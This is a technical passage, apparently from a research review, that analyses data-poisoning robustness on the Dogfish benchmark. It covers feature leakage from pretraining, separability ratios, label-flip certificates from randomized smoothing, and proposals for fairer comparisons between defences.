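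The defended and undefended classifiers should also use the same feature extractor, but in the main Dogfish comparison by Rosenfeld and colleagues they do not. The defence used the held-out ResNet-50. The undefended classifier used a pretrained Inception network, and the researchers do not mention removing dogs and fish from its training data. Leakage probably helped the undefended classifier, but that classifier also had many more weights with which to fit the flipped labels, and it is hard to say which difference mattered more. The researchers also trained a plain linear classifier on the held-out features but report only its clean accuracy. Attacking that classifier would have given a much fairer comparison.

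### Is the leaky version more realistic?

There is a good argument for leaving dogs and fish in the pretraining data. A company that wants to sort photographs of dogs and fish will download a network already trained on both rather than spend days training one without them. Suya and colleagues note that Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning service, trains linear models for images on top of pretrained extractors. The extractors that Lu and colleagues have in mind are trained on potentially unlimited unlabelled data, and any large collection of photographs from the web is bound to contain dogs and fish. If benchmarks should resemble real systems, the original Dogfish is arguably better than a version that removes these classes from pretraining, and a defence still works even if it depends on a good extractor.

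Someone who wants to know how much damage an attacker could do to a company's classifier should test the feature extractor that the company uses. Removing the target classes before pretraining would make the classifier look more fragile than it is.

But if the company's extractor already recognises dogs and fish, the company has little reason to collect labels from strangers. It could use the network's original outputs or label a few dozen pictures itself. People depend on untrusted labels mostly when nobody has labelled the thing they care about, such as a new type of spam or a fault in a new product. Their extractor will have been trained on related things but not on the target classes. Held-out-class pretraining imitates this situation with classes for which the tester has reliable labels. Suya and colleagues also call the version without trucks and ships the "more realistic" one.

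Each version is realistic for some users. The original Dogfish measures how vulnerable a classifier is when its extractor has already learned the classes, while the held-out version measures how well a defence protects a classifier that must learn new classes from labels under attack. The held-out version is more useful for comparing defences, because a good result on the original may owe very little to the defence. An extractor pretrained without labels on all the images falls between the two, and is a reasonable stand-in for the systems that Lu and colleagues describe.

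Suya and colleagues suggest another intermediate version, in which the extractor's training data include a few clean images from the target classes. This would suit an organisation that has checked a few of its own examples and must get the rest from outside. A tester could vary the number of these images from zero to several thousand and plot robustness against it, which would be more useful than choosing a single version as the realistic one.

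Leakage matters less when a tester only wants to rank two defences on the same features, since both get the same help. Even then, very good features can push both scores so close to 100% that no difference is visible.

### Checklist for a new pair of classes

1. Define both groups with WordNet identifiers and publish the full list of deleted classes. State what happens to borderline cases, as with dingoes in a dog class.
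2. Count the classes and images that remain. If the two groups make up most of the dataset, as in the ten-digit MNIST task, use features learned without labels or pretrain on another dataset.
3. Search the remaining images for members of the target classes. An ordinary ImageNet network can flag likely ones, for example dogs in pictures of sleds, and a person can check them.
4. Compare every benchmark image with the pretraining images and delete copies. Do this even if the two come from different datasets, because Jain and colleagues found that ImageNet training images had leaked into the CIFAR-10 test set.
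5. Delete the target classes from the validation images too, if these help to decide when to stop training or which settings to use. For dogs and fish, this means 6,700 images.
6. Start pretraining from random weights. A downloaded network would bring back everything that the deletion was meant to remove.
7. Freeze the extractor before using any label that the attacker can change. If PCA follows, fit it without labels, and on images that the attacker cannot alter if the attack involves images.
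8. Pretrain control networks with all classes present and with an equal number of random classes removed. Keep the architecture and training settings the same, and use several random selections.
9. Run the defended and undefended classifiers on each extractor, and report how well each extractor's original outputs can separate the target classes without any benchmark labels.

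## How much the features decide the measured robustness

Removing dogs and fish from pretraining is useful only if the features strongly affect a classifier's measured robustness. Suya and colleagues provide the best evidence that they do. They attacked undefended linear classifiers on seven two-class tasks, adding poison equal to 3% of the training set. The error rose by 2.4 percentage points on the most resistant task and by 33.1 on the least resistant. The four attacks they tried did about equally well on any one task, so the choice of attack explains little of the difference. Suya and colleagues attribute it to how far apart the two classes are in feature space and how far out the attacker may place poison.

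### Three lengths on a line

A linear classifier's decision depends on an image only through w·h(x), the weighted sum of its features. One can therefore picture the images as points on a line, with most dogs towards one end and most fish towards the other. Suya and colleagues measure three lengths on this line:

Sep = |mean of w·h(x) for dogs − mean of w·h(x) for fish|

SD = √(p₁ · variance among dogs + p₂ · variance among fish)

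Size = largest w·z − smallest w·z, over all permitted poison points z.

Sep is the separability, the distance between the class means. SD is the projected standard deviation, the typical spread within a class; p₁ and p₂ are the shares of dogs and fish. Size is the projected constraint size, the length of the part of the line where poison may lie. Doubling every weight doubles all three lengths without changing any prediction, so only their ratios are comparable between tasks. The researchers use Sep/SD and Sep/Size, computed with the weights of a classifier trained on clean data.

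A high Sep/SD means few images lie near the boundary, so a small shift causes few errors. A high Sep/Size means the attacker cannot place poison very far out relative to the distance between the classes. This matters because the hinge loss keeps growing with distance, so a mislabelled point far out on the line pulls harder on the classifier than one close to the boundary.

Suya and colleagues work out the best possible attack exactly for images with a single feature, two bell-shaped classes of equal width, and a classifier with a weight that can only be +1 or −1. This attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. This shifts the boundary or, if the poison is strong enough, makes the classifier swap the two classes.

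A simplified calculation shows when the swap can happen. Suppose the classes hardly overlap and sit in the middle of the permitted range, and let ε be the poisoning budget as a share of the clean data. If the classifier keeps the correct direction, its loss on the poison is about ε(1 + Size/2). If it reverses direction, its loss on the clean data is about 1 + Sep/2. Reversal gives the lower loss only if ε is greater than Sep/Size. In this simple case, an attacker therefore needs a budget of more than 5% to reverse the classifier when Sep/Size is 0.05, and more than 23% when it is 0.23.

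### A bound on the damage

With many features, Suya and colleagues can no longer find the best attack, but they prove a limit on what it can do:

error after poisoning ≤ L + ε · ℓ(Size).

L, the average loss of the clean classifier on clean data, is small when the classes are compact and far apart. The second term is the most the poison can add. It equals the budget multiplied by ℓ(Size), the loss on a mislabelled point at distance Size from the boundary. For the hinge loss, ℓ(Size) is 1 + Size.

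The proof has three steps. A misclassified image has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned classifier's error can't exceed its average loss on clean data, and adding its loss on the poison can't reduce the total. Training minimizes this total, so the poisoned classifier's total is no larger than the clean classifier's on the same poisoned data. Finally, if the clean boundary passes through the permitted region, no poison point can lie further than Size on the wrong side of it.

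The bound can be very loose. If the class means lie one unit on either side of the boundary, Sep is 2. With Sep/Size at 0.05, Size is 40, and a 3% budget gives a second term of 0.03 × 41, or 123%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. But the second step also works with any other classifier in place of the clean one, so a tester can look for one that gives a smaller total.

### Dogfish between digits and spam

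Suya and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each task, using the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. The last column below, Size/Sep, is the length of the poison's permitted range divided by the gap between the class means.

| Task | Clean error | Rise with 3% poison | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Range open to poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 (handwritten digits) | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 | About 4 gaps |
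| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 | About 4 gaps |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 | About 3 gaps |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 | About 7 gaps |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 | About 20 gaps |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 | About 100 gaps |
| Enron without the emails nearest the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 | About 100 gaps |

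On Dogfish, poison points can lie anywhere in a range about 20 times as long as the distance between the average dog and the average fish. On MNIST 1–7, the range is about four times the distance between the average 1 and the average 7. Dogfish has a better Sep/SD than MNIST 4–9, but poisoning does slightly more damage on Dogfish, probably because the range for poison points is so much larger.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. In the table, poisoning does the most damage to the filtered Enron task, which has the lowest clean error, and hardly any to Adult, which has the highest. So the original Dogfish's 99% clean accuracy is not by itself evidence that the classifier resists poisoning.

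The two ratios are also only summaries. If the emails formed two equal bell curves 1.18 standard deviations apart, the best boundary would misclassify about 28% of them, but the clean error on Enron is 2.9%. The emails clearly don't form bell curves along the line, so the exact one-feature result cannot strictly apply to them.

The 7.9-point rise on Dogfish is the least certain number in the table. The attacks could use the test images and fitted them so closely that the test error reached 31.8%, while the error on the clean training images reached only 6.5%. Suya and colleagues say that they considered both to better estimate the error on new images, but they do not explain how they arrived at a poisoned error of 8.7%. Averaging over all 2,400 images would give 12.8%. In their slides, they label the 8.7% simply as test error. On the test images alone, the rise on Dogfish is 31.0 points,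 about the same as on Enron, and Sep/SD separates the robust tasks from the vulnerable ones much less clearly.

The upper bounds computed for Dogfish have a related weakness. Suya and colleagues searched for the classifier that gives the smallest bound and calculated that poisoning could raise the error to at most 34.9% on Dogfish and 20.1% on MNIST 1–7. The best attacks reached 8.7% and 3.6%, so either much stronger attacks exist or the bounds are far too loose. Strictly, the bounds are on training error, and they carry over to test error only if the two are close, which they were not on Dogfish.

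### Is the room for poison really the cause?

Comparing seven tasks can show only a correlation, because the tasks differ in many ways. Suya and colleagues therefore also modified a single task, MNIST 1–7, by letting the poison's pixel values exceed the normal maximum. This widens the range permitted to the poison but leaves the clean data and the clean classifier unchanged.

| Largest pixel value allowed in the poison | Sep/Size | Rise with 3% poison |
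|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0.23 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 points |

With a limit of five, the digits have the same Sep/Size as Dogfish and almost exactly the same rise in error. This is good evidence that the room for poison by itself affects how much the error rises. However, the close match may be a coincidence, given the doubts about the Dogfish figure, and no real image has pixels five times brighter than white.

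The effect of class separation is harder to isolate. The researchers replaced digits far from the boundary with copies of digits near it, which lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55 and increased the damage from 2.4 to 8.1 points. However, Sep/Size also fell by about half, so the drop in either ratio could explain the added damage. They describe both experiments as preliminary and do not claim to have proved a cause.

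### Where the factor of 20 comes from

For Dogfish, Suya and colleagues let each of the poison's features take any value between the smallest and largest found in the real images. The furthest point in one direction then has every feature at whichever extreme pushes it that way, so

Size = |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … and Sep = |w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …|,

where rᵢ is the range of feature i and dᵢ the difference between its averages for dogs and fish. Sep/Size is thus a weighted average of dᵢ/rᵢ over the features, in which a feature counts as negative if its difference works against the overall separation. On Dogfish, this means that dogs and fish differ by only about 5% of a feature's range on average. A single odd photograph can stretch a range considerably.

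The attacker is also allowed to push all 2,048 features to their extremes at once, which probably no photograph would do. The factor of 20 therefore depends on both the Inception features and the rule for permitted poison. A stricter rule would shrink the factor, and Suya and colleagues think outlier filters work this way.

Label-flipping attacks have no such room, because they don't change the photographs' features. If each class is roughly bell-shaped, almost all the photographs lie within three standard deviations of their class mean. The whole collection then spans about 5.14 + 6 = 11 standard deviations, a little over twice the distance between the class means. The damage that Suya and colleagues found on Dogfish is therefore a poor guide to the benchmark that Rosenfeld and colleagues made from it, where the attacker can only flip labels. Sep/SD should matter more there than Sep/Size.

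### Trucks and ships, with and without leakage

In the comparisons so far, the features and the data both varied. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with trucks and ships, Suya and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the feature extractor. One extractor was LeNet, a small early image network. The others were copies of one ResNet-18 saved at different points in its training, from 1 epoch (one pass through the data) to 120 epochs. As on Dogfish, each feature of a poison point had to stay between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the clean data.

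The first experiment left both classes in the pretraining data, and the second removed them. The charts show the damage as colours, so readers can only estimate the values.

| | Trucks and ships in pretraining | Trucks and ships removed |
|---|---|---|
| Extractors compared | 6 | 8 |
| Sep/SD | Roughly 4 to 6 | Roughly 3.2 to 3.8 |
| Sep/Size | Roughly 0.15 to 0.35 | Roughly 0.06 to 0.20 |
| Colour scale for the rise in error | 0 to 6 points | 0 to 22.5 points |
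| Correlation of the rise with Sep/SD | −0.98 | −0.66 |
| Correlation of the rise with Sep/Size | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| Correlation of the rise with epochs (ResNet-18 only) | −0.95 | −0.99 |

In both experiments, training the ResNet-18 for longer made the classifier built on its features less vulnerable to poisoning. In the first, longer training could have helped simply by teaching the network more about trucks and ships. The second removed those classes from the network's training data, so general improvements in the features must also protect the classifier.

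Suya and colleagues call the conclusions of the two experiments similar, which is fair for the trend but not for the amount of damage. If the colour scales fit the data, the classifier lost about 6 points with the worst extractor when pretraining included trucks and ships, and more than 20 when it didn't. The classes were also clearly less well separated when trucks and ships were left out. The difference in damage matters more than the trend to anyone building a benchmark, because it suggests that leakage can hide most of the damage an attack would otherwise do. By comparison, a pair of outlier filters reduced the rise on Enron by only about 6 points.

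Some of the difference may come from having a fifth fewer pretraining images, and there was no control run with two other classes removed to check this. The charts also leave out the clean error, which may have been higher after removal.

The correlations are also uncertain. The −0.66 for Sep/SD comes from only eight extractors, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.93 and +0.08. That range assumes the extractors are independent, but seven of them are snapshots of the same network. Leaving out LeNet strengthens the correlation to −0.90. Suya and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because the two ratios no longer always improved together when the extractor was not trained on the classes.

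Both experiments used small CIFAR-10 images and an indiscriminate attacker who adds points, so the size of the effect could be quite different for label flips on Dogfish. Both ratios take little time to compute on a laptop, so anyone with the Dogfish photographs could compare them on ordinary and held-out features before running any attack and see how much of the class separation came from leakage.

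### When the more accurate extractor loses more

In experiments by Lu and colleagues, better features did not always give more robustness. Their extractor pretrained on ImageNet classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than the one pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself, 93.03% against 89.71%, but every attack that added a small amount of poison did more damage to the ImageNet extractor. They favor the explanation that the data changed between pretraining and the final task. The ImageNet extractor also has more features, which could make poisoning more effective.

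Whether the ImageNet extractor is less robust depends on whether one measures the drop in accuracy or the accuracy after the attack. When the poison had to resemble real photographs, the simplest version of the paper's strongest attack lowered the ImageNet extractor's accuracy more than the other extractor's, but its final accuracy was still higher, at 88.63% against 87.21%. Without that restriction, its final accuracy was lower, at 53.68% against 60.17%. A comparison of extractors should therefore report the accuracy before and after the attack as well as the drop.

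Lu and colleagues also developed a stronger attack that first computes which features the poison should have, then alters real images to produce them. In its most restrained form, with 3% poison, it cut accuracy by 6.30 points for the CIFAR-10 extractor and by 21.53 for the ImageNet one. But about 12% of the poisoned images for the ImageNet extractor had abnormally large pixel values, which a simple check would catch. After the researchers removed these images, the drop was only 7.21 points, so they accounted for most of the apparent difference between the extractors.

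*SaTML Rebuttal*, their replies to the conference's reviewers, reports the same pattern of results in early tests with Inception v3, the network behind the original Dogfish, although that network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 78%. They also tried poison made for one extractor on another. Images that had cut accuracy by 29.54 points with a ResNet-18 cut it by only 6.23 points with a ResNet-50. A tester who compares extractors therefore needs to make new poison for each one, since otherwise the second extractor will look robust merely because the attack was designed for the first.

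Freezing the extractor can affect measured robustness far more than the choice of pretraining data. Lu and colleagues tested an attack that slightly alters every training image, so that a network learns the alterations instead of the objects. The attack cut the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 by 74.84 points. The drop was 26.43 points when training started from the pretrained weights and could change all of them, and 7.55 points when the extractor stayed frozen. Freezing the ImageNet extractor instead gave a similar drop, 7.88 points. None of these classifiers had a defence.

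### Features and attacks on single predictions

Good features should also help against single-image attacks, at least in theory. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Suya and colleagues discuss, holds that the best possible defence can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to

N/n,

where N is the size of the training set and n is the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner could get the test image right. Its proposers proved it only for some special cases, and the constant of proportionality is generally unknown. But it offers a simple account of why leakage matters. If an extractor that already knows dogs and fish reduces n from 100 to 10, the tolerable amount of poison grows tenfold, even though N is still 1,800.

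Frozen features do not protect equally against every kind of attack. *SaTML Rebuttal* notes that indiscriminate attacks were less effective with a frozen extractor than when the whole network was trained, whereas Shafahi and colleagues found the reverse for single-image attacks. Linear classifiers can also be fragile when an attacker alters labels to change just one prediction. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) reports average robustness as low as 3% in that setting.

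Research on attacks that alter the test image, not the training data, suggests something similar. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) finds that pretrained networks largely keep their strengths and weaknesses with a new linear classifier trained on top for a new task. For example, one attack reduced the performance of a network pretrained with MoCo v3, the contrastive method behind Lu and colleagues' ImageNet extractor, by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% with a new linear classifier. Poisoning changes the linear classifier itself, so this result cannot replace a poisoning test on each extractor.

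## A worked test: certifying predictions against flipped labels

A classifier's measured robustness can depend heavily on its features, so a test of a defence has to separate their effect from that of the defence. The main published test on the held-out version of Dogfish doesn't separate the two. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that their classifier gets 81.3% of the test images right even if an attacker flips 23 of the 1,800 training labels, whereas an undefended classifier got less than 1% right under their attack. The arithmetic behind the result shows that the random noise in their method makes the proof possible but doesn't add any robustness.

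### A vote among classifiers trained on noisy labels

Earlier researchers used randomized smoothing to protect a classifier from small changes to the test image. They added random noise to many copies of the image and took a majority vote. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) adds the noise to the training labels instead. In principle, the defender copies the training set many times, flips each label in each copy with a small probability q, trains a classifier on every copy and lets the classifiers vote on the test image. Because the labels are already noisy, a few extra flips by an attacker have little effect and cannot overturn a lopsided vote. A larger margin in the vote certifies the prediction against more flips.

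Training thousands of classifiers would be slow, so the researchers use least squares, which makes retraining almost free. Let the label y be 1 for a dog and 0 for a fish, and let X be the table of training features, with one row per image. The classifier computes a score for a test image x and answers "dog" if the score is at least ½. The score is

α·y = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + α₁₈₀₀y₁₈₀₀, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h(x).

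The number λ sets the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. Each αᵢ is the weight of training label i in the score for this test image, and it depends only on the images. Flipping a label from dog to fish lowers the score by αᵢ and changes nothing else. The defender can therefore compute α once per test image, then find the retrained model's score for any new set of labels by adding up 1,800 numbers.

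The proof requires α to stay fixed when labels change, which the published method does not strictly guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ with a formula that includes the training error of an unpenalised fit. Flipping labels changes that error, which changes λ and therefore α. The effect of 23 flips may be slight, but a strict certificate requires choosing λ without using labels the attacker can change.

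### Bounding the losing vote without sampling

Suppose the majority prediction for a test image is "dog". A classifier trained on a noisy copy of the training set predicts "fish" if the copy's random label flips push the score below ½. The defender needs to know the probability of this happening, which we can call the losing share.

Rosenfeld and colleagues limit it with a Chernoff bound, a standard tool for the probability of rare sums. For any positive number t, the quantity e^(t(½ − α·y)) is at least 1 whenever a copy votes "fish", and it is never negative. Its average over all possible noise therefore can't be smaller than the losing share. Because the labels flip independently, the average splits into one factor per label:

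losing share ≤ e^(t/2) × (factor for label 1) × … × (factor for label 1,800).

The factor is q + (1 − q)e^(−tαᵢ) for a dog label and (1 − q) + q·e^(−tαᵢ) for a fish label. The inequality holds for every positive t, so the defender chooses the t that minimizes the right-hand side. Taking logarithms makes this a convex problem in one variable, which a computer solves quickly. The method doesn't sample random labels, so the certificate holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

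### From the vote to a number of flips

An attacker who flips r labels shifts the whole collection of noisy copies. Rosenfeld and colleagues measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. Each flipped label adds

(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q).

A general result on smoothing guarantees that the winner of the vote stays the same as long as the total shift is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)), where p is the winner's share of the vote. Dividing the permitted total by the amount per flip gives the certified number of flips:

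r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

Both logarithms are negative, so the result is positive. An evenly split vote, with p = ½, certifies no flips at all.

On Dogfish, the best results came from q = 0.0001. The denominator is then about −18.42, so certifying 23 flips requires log(4p(1 − p)) to be −423.6 or lower. Since p is almost exactly 1, the losing share can be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵. The limit for a single flip is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, and each further flip makes it about 100 million times smaller.

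A defender can't establish such numbers by sampling. If the defender draws N noisy copies and none votes for the loser, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence only that the losing share is below about 3/N. Certifying one flip would take more than a billion draws, and certifying 23 would take about 10¹⁸⁵.

Ordinary computer arithmetic also fails, because it keeps only about 16 significant digits and so rounds a winning share of 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ to exactly 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a high-precision library, but the computation quickly became too demanding for q below 0.0001. Storing the logarithm of the losing share would probably avoid most of the trouble, because the formula only needs the logarithm.

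Raising the noise level q reduces the effect of each label the attacker flips, but it also makes the vote closer. On the handwritten ones and sevens, noise of 30% or more gave useful certificates. On Dogfish, even 1% noise was worse than 0.01%.

### The results on Dogfish

The table below gives lower bounds for the certified classifier and upper bounds, obtained from an attack, for the undefended one. The true difference between the two is at least as large as the difference shown.

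| Labels flipped | Share of training labels | Certified accuracy, q = 0.0001 | Certified accuracy, q = 0.01 | Undefended, after attack | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 29.3% | 50% |
| 25 | 1.4% | 80.8% | 75.8% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 2.8% | 71.5% | 66.2% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 51.7% | 42.5% | 0% | 50% |
| 150 | 8.3% | 32.7% | 23.7% | 0% | 50% |

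Rosenfeld and colleagues also list 93.7% for q = 0.05 at one flip. This is probably a copying error, since it matches the undefended figure and the next entry for q = 0.05, at ten flips, is only 78.3%.

The headline result lets an attacker choose a different set of 23 flips for each of the 600 test images, and together these sets could include nearly every label in the training set. If all the test images faced the same 23 flips, the defended classifier would still get at least 81.3% right, but the undefended one might do far better than 1%.

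For each test image, the researchers estimated which training label had the most influence on the prediction, flipped that label, updated the estimates and went on to the next label. After each flip, they recorded which test images had changed class. They could therefore have counted how many predictions one set of flips can change, but the paper does not report this.

### What differed besides the defence

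The paper's appendix confirms that the undefended classifier used Inception features and the defended one used the held-out ResNet-50. Leakage should have helped the undefended classifier, so it can't explain the poor result. The number of features, five against Inception's usual 2,048, probably matters more. In unpenalised least squares, each training label has a weight in the score for its own image, and these weights add up to the number of features as long as there are more images than features. With five features and 1,800 images, the average weight is therefore 5/1,800, or 0.3%. With 2,048 features, the classifier can fit all 1,800 labels exactly, so each label alone determines the score for its own image. A flipped label can then have a large effect on similar test images. These figures are only a guide because the undefended model used logistic regression, but Koh and Liang's Inception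 classifier also fitted every training label.

The undefended classifier thus used a different extractor, number of features and loss function, and had no noise. Of these differences, only the lack of noise had no effect on the predictions.

### At this noise level, smoothing changes no predictions

With q = 0.0001 and 1,800 labels, the chance that a noisy copy contains no random flips is 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰, or 83.5%. These copies are identical to the training set, so the classifiers trained on them all make the same prediction. Because they form a majority, the vote always equals the prediction of one ordinary least-squares classifier trained on the labels as given, no matter which labels an attacker has flipped.

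At q = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier is the same as the plain classifier, because more than half of the copies of the training set have no flipped labels. This remains true until q reaches about 0.0004, so smoothing would start to matter only above that level. The classifier's robustness at q = 0.0001 must therefore come from the five features, the squared-error loss and the penalty on large weights.

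A plain least-squares classifier can be certified without the vote, the Chernoff bound or the high-precision arithmetic. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, show how to find the exact number of flips needed to change a prediction by sorting. For an image classified as a dog, the procedure calculates how far each possible flip would lower the score, orders the flips from largest effect to smallest, and applies them until the score falls below ½. No smaller set of flips would be enough, because the effects add up. For example, if the score were 0.805 and the largest effects were all 0.01, the prediction would survive 30 flips and change at the 31st.

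The closed-form formula for r gives a much lower bound. Suppose k flips are enough to change the plain classifier's prediction. The noise makes exactly those flips with probability roughly 10⁻⁴ᵏ, so the losing share is at least that large. The formula therefore certifies no more than about k/2 flips, while sorting would certify k − 1. If the Dogfish figures come from this formula, as the published algorithm suggests, at least 51.7% of the test images keep their predictions under 200 flips, not just 100.

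Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a tighter rule that certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote, and they may have used it for some results. They attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels with the largest effects on the score, and report that the resulting upper bound is close to the certificate. This would be surprising if the certificate covered only half the flips. Computing the exact count would settle the question and would take seconds for 600 test images.

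Other results also suggest that much of the robustness comes from the penalty on large weights. On the handwritten ones and sevens, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that removing this penalty raised clean accuracy to almost 100% but greatly reduced the number of flips they could certify. Meyer and colleagues found that a larger penalty made plain least squares more robust but less accurate.

With the penalty chosen for accuracy, Meyer and colleagues found that 84.4% of predictions on ones and sevens were safe against flips of 1% of the labels, 38.8% against 3% and 7.0% against 6%. With q = 0.3, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 57.3% accuracy at 1,000 flips (7.7% of the labels). But they had learned 50 features from the other eight digits, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of smoothing either.

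### A like-for-like comparison

A fair test changes one thing at a time. The runs below would show where the robustness on Dogfish comes from.

| Features | Classifier | Noise q | What a comparison with the first run shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ResNet-50, 5 features | Least squares | 0 | The starting point |
| Held-out ResNet-50, 5 features | Least squares | 0.01 | Effect of smoothing |
| Held-out ResNet-50, 5 features | Logistic regression | 0 | Effect of the loss function |
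| Held-out ResNet-50, 2,048 features | Least squares | 0 | Effect of compressing the features |
| Inception, 5 features | Least squares | 0 | Effect of the extractor, including leakage |

The sorting method gives exact answers for the three least-squares runs without noise, as long as λ is fixed in advance. The smoothed run needs both a certificate and an attack. Sorting doesn't give exact answers for logistic regression, because changing one label changes the influence of all the others. A tester could instead use the method from *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023), which estimates how much each relabelling would change the predicted probability and then searches for a small set that flips the prediction. A successful set gives only an upper bound on the number of labels that must change, and the search can fail. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted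 Data Poisoning* reports that the method found a set for every test point on only two of 15 datasets.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested a second version of Dogfish, which has no pretraining and so no feature leakage. Its features come from RICA, a method that learns a set of visual patterns and rebuilds each small patch of an image from only a few of them. Certified accuracy was lower than with the ResNet-50. The researchers call it reasonable but show it only in a plot.

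The drop from the ResNet-50 to RICA shows the value of general visual features learned from more than a million other photographs. It does not measure leakage, because the ResNet-50 had not trained on the target classes. Adding a run on ordinary ImageNet features would place the held-out ResNet-50 between a classifier that uses no outside data and one whose features were trained on the target classes.

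### Two simple baselines

The certified accuracy for q = 0.0001 is less than two points above the constant classifier's 50% at 100 flips and well below it at 150. The smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy at 150 flips may still be above 50%, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. The undefended classifier's accuracy falls below the constant classifier's before ten flips.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a baseline that relies very little on the labels but is more useful than a constant classifier. They divided the unlabelled images of handwritten ones and sevens into two clusters, then used the 13,007 training labels only to decide which cluster was which. The resulting classifier was correct on 95.5% of the test images, and flipping 5,952 labels (45.8%) could not change any prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues' best certified accuracy on the same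 task at 2,000 flips was under 70%.

The same trick might work very well on Dogfish. If clustering put 90% of the training images in the right group, accuracy would stay near 90% until an attacker flipped about 720 of the 1,800 labels, enough to swap the names of the clusters. Inception's features may well form a dog cluster and a fish cluster without labels, and it would be useful to know whether the held-out features do too. If they do, a certificate of 51.7% at 100 flips is not very impressive. Levine and Feizi did not try Dogfish, but the experiment needs no new pretraining, and a tester could run it alongside the constant classifier.

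### Later certificates for flipped labels

Later researchers have certified predictions against far more flips, but mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rosenfeld and colleagues seem to have published the only label-flip certificates on Dogfish.

Levine and Feizi train many classifiers on separate parts of the labelled data and have them vote, so one flipped label can change only one vote. They also let the attacker choose a new set of flips for each test image. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were certifiably correct at 392 flips, compared with 175 flips for Rosenfeld and colleagues. On MNIST, the figures were 645 and fewer than 200.

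The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer, because both groups used features from SimCLR, a contrastive method that needs no labels. On MNIST, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 simple pixel patterns and had a clean accuracy below 60%, while Levine and Feizi used a network pretrained without labels and reached 93.9%. Some of the improvement on MNIST must therefore come from better features, as on Dogfish.

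More recent work returns to exact certificates for single classifiers. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) treats a very wide neural network as a kernel method, which classifies an image by its similarity to the training images. It then uses integer programming to search for the most damaging label flips. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that this search handles only a few hundred labelled points, so Dogfish's 1,800 would probably be too many.

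Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove this limit. With a strong enough penalty, the network's prediction becomes a vote of the training labels, weighted by similarity. For two classes, the best attack is again to flip the labels with the largest contributions first. They also certify kernel regression, whose formula has the same α·y form as the least-squares classifier on Dogfish. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks approximate more closely as they get wider.

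On CIFAR-10, their single classifier still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, whereas Levine and Feizi could certify nothing beyond 500. On ones and sevens, a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble of the same models had none. Dividing up the labels can evidently lose robustness that the underlying classifier already has.

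Mohgaonkar and colleagues report a 26.5% gain on CIFAR-10, from a median of 173 flips with 1,000 parts to 219 with ten, using the same kind of classifier in both cases. But both numbers are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi report with a different classifier.

Dogfish would suit the new method well because the table of similarities between its 1,800 training images would be small. The researchers ran a single kernel regression model only on ones and sevens because this table becomes too large on the full datasets.

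*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) includes an experiment closer to held-out Dogfish. It pretrains a network on medical images of healthy eyes and two diseases, then trains only the final layers to recognise a further disease whose labels may be wrong. The method tracks how far poisoned data could move every parameter during training. Accuracy after an attack stayed within the certified limits, but the attack was a weak test of those limits because it flipped labels at random. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the method certified much less than their own method on CIFAR-10.

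*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) extends smoothing to attackers who alter images as well as labels. It trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to both features and labels. Altered images would be closer to the threat in the original Dogfish experiments than label flips are.

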